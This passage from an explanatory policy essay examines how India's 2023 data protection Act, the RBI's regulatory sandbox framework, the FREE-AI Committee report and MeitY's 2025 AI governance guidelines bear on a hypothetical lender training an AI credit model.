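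For five years after the Act begins, the broadest power lets the government exempt any firm or class of firms from any provision for a set period. The government could use this power to recreate the 2019 bill's AI sandbox, but the Act doesn't require the certified privacy policy, compensation or 36-month limit that the bill did. The Act also gives the government the decision that the bill had given to a regulator.

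Under a notification of 13 November 2025, most of the Act's duties, along with the exemptions, take effect only in May 2027, 18 months after that date. The Reserve Bank of India's *Enabling Framework for Regulatory Sandbox* (February 2024) had already required firms in the bank's sandbox to comply with the Act.

The full framework, reprinted in TaxGuru's *RBI's Updated Regulatory Sandbox Framework*, applies this condition to all the data in a test and rules out legal waivers. The framework is not entirely consistent, since it lists "statutory restrictions" among the things the RBI may relax and "statutory requirements" among those it may not. But it is clear that the RBI's sandbox offers no exemption from the Act, which settles the question Shashidhar raised in 2020, at least for that sandbox. On paper, the invented lender would have to follow the Act during a test even before the Act bound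 its competitors.

The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) has since proposed a second sandbox, specifically for AI. It recommended giving firms shared computing power, AI models and good data, so that they could develop and check their products before using them on customers. Firms would get these "without any regulatory relaxations", and AI products could still enter the existing sandbox for live tests. The proposal is much closer to the Centre for Internet and Society's idea of a data sandbox than to clause 40. If the shared data were properly anonymised, the lender could use it to look for useful predictors without collecting everything from its own applicants.

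The committee also recommended lighter compliance for AI products that bring more people into the financial system, and gave loans under 100,000 rupees as an example. This would ease requirements such as checks on the model, but lenders would still have to comply with the 2023 Act. Yet the committee classes credit decisions as a high-risk use of AI. A small loan limits what the lender can lose, but a wrong refusal may matter more to someone with no other source of credit. These recommendations don't change the rules by themselves.

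The electronics ministry, MeitY, launched its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) in November 2025. At the launch, the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, said that India was focusing on sandboxes for innovation, according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). But the guidelines did not bring back the exemptions in clause 40. According to a summary by the law firm JSA (2025), they left two questions to be resolved as the 2023 Act is implemented: whether developers should have an exemption for training models on public data, and how limits on the purposes data is used for can work with modern AI.

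The Act already excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. The lender could therefore train its model on what applicants had posted openly about their own work, but not automatically on what others had posted about them. Bank transactions and phone bills are private, so an exemption for public data wouldn't cover them. The lender would still need each applicant's consent to use them for a stated purpose, and would have to choose that purpose before it knew which data the model could use.
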